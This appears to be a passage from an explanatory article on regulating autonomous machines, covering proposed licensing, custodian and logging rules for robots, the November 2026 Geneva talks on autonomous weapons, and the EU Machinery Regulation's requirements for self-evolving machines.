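Englert and colleagues would prefer that nobody develop lethal autonomous weapons. In case someone does, they recommend rules, many modelled on those for cars, for these weapons and other intelligent machines. Every machine would carry a unique identifier showing its nation, manufacturer and model. Only governments could own or operate lethal machines, and civilians would have to pass a test to get a licence to operate other kinds.

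Each autonomous robot would also have a legal custodian, registered with a national or international authority, who would be responsible if it did something wrong. Appointing this person in advance would close the legal part of Matthias's responsibility gap, even if the custodian could not predict what the robot would do, but it would not show that the custodian deserved moral blame.

Manufacturers would need approval for each type of machine, and to get it they would have to provide the computer-checkable proof of their software. The recommendations are unusual because they require proof as well as documentation. But they have no rule for software that keeps changing after approval, which the proof might no longer cover.

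Finally, Englert and colleagues want each machine to keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The machine would sign every entry with a secret key stored in tamper-resistant hardware. Anyone could read the log and check the signatures, but nobody without the key could forge an entry. Investigators could then work out what happened before an accident. However, a signature shows only which machine made an entry and that nobody has altered it since. The entry could still be false, for example if a faulty sensor reported that the road was empty when it wasn't.

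### The 2026 Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The UN Secretary-General had called for them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but they did not. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

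Before the conference, Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says the conference settled on "develop" instead.

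The conference's president said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can regulate, Yeni Şafak reports. The outcome does not yet require anyone to provide a proof, test result or document. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, according to Anews, and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

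### The EU Machinery Regulation

Rules for civilian robots are more developed. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that industry standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for human supervision, predictability and limits on operation. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will add legal requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves. The regulation covers factory robots and many other machines, but not weapons or ordinary road vehicles.

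The regulation describes such machines as having "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Before selling one, the manufacturer must assess its risks, including foreseeable hazards from the way its behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must also set limits for the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

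These requirements exclude certain behaviours but do not require anyone to predict what the robot will do. A manufacturer does not need to know which routes a warehouse cart will learn, as long as the cart never leaves its permitted area. The manufacturer could meet this requirement with a fixed monitor that stops the cart before it reaches the boundary.

The regulation does not require a mathematical proof, however. Manufacturers must compile technical documentation that includes their risk assessment and the results of calculations and tests. They must also hand over the source code of the safety software if an authority has good reason to ask for it and needs it to check compliance. The machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time.

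Manufacturers can assess compliance themselves for most machines. They need an independent body to do it if a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the robot. A learning system that only plans the cart's routes does not trigger this requirement if a separate, fixed system keeps the cart away from people. The extra assessment gives manufacturers a reason not to use self-evolving systems for safety functions.
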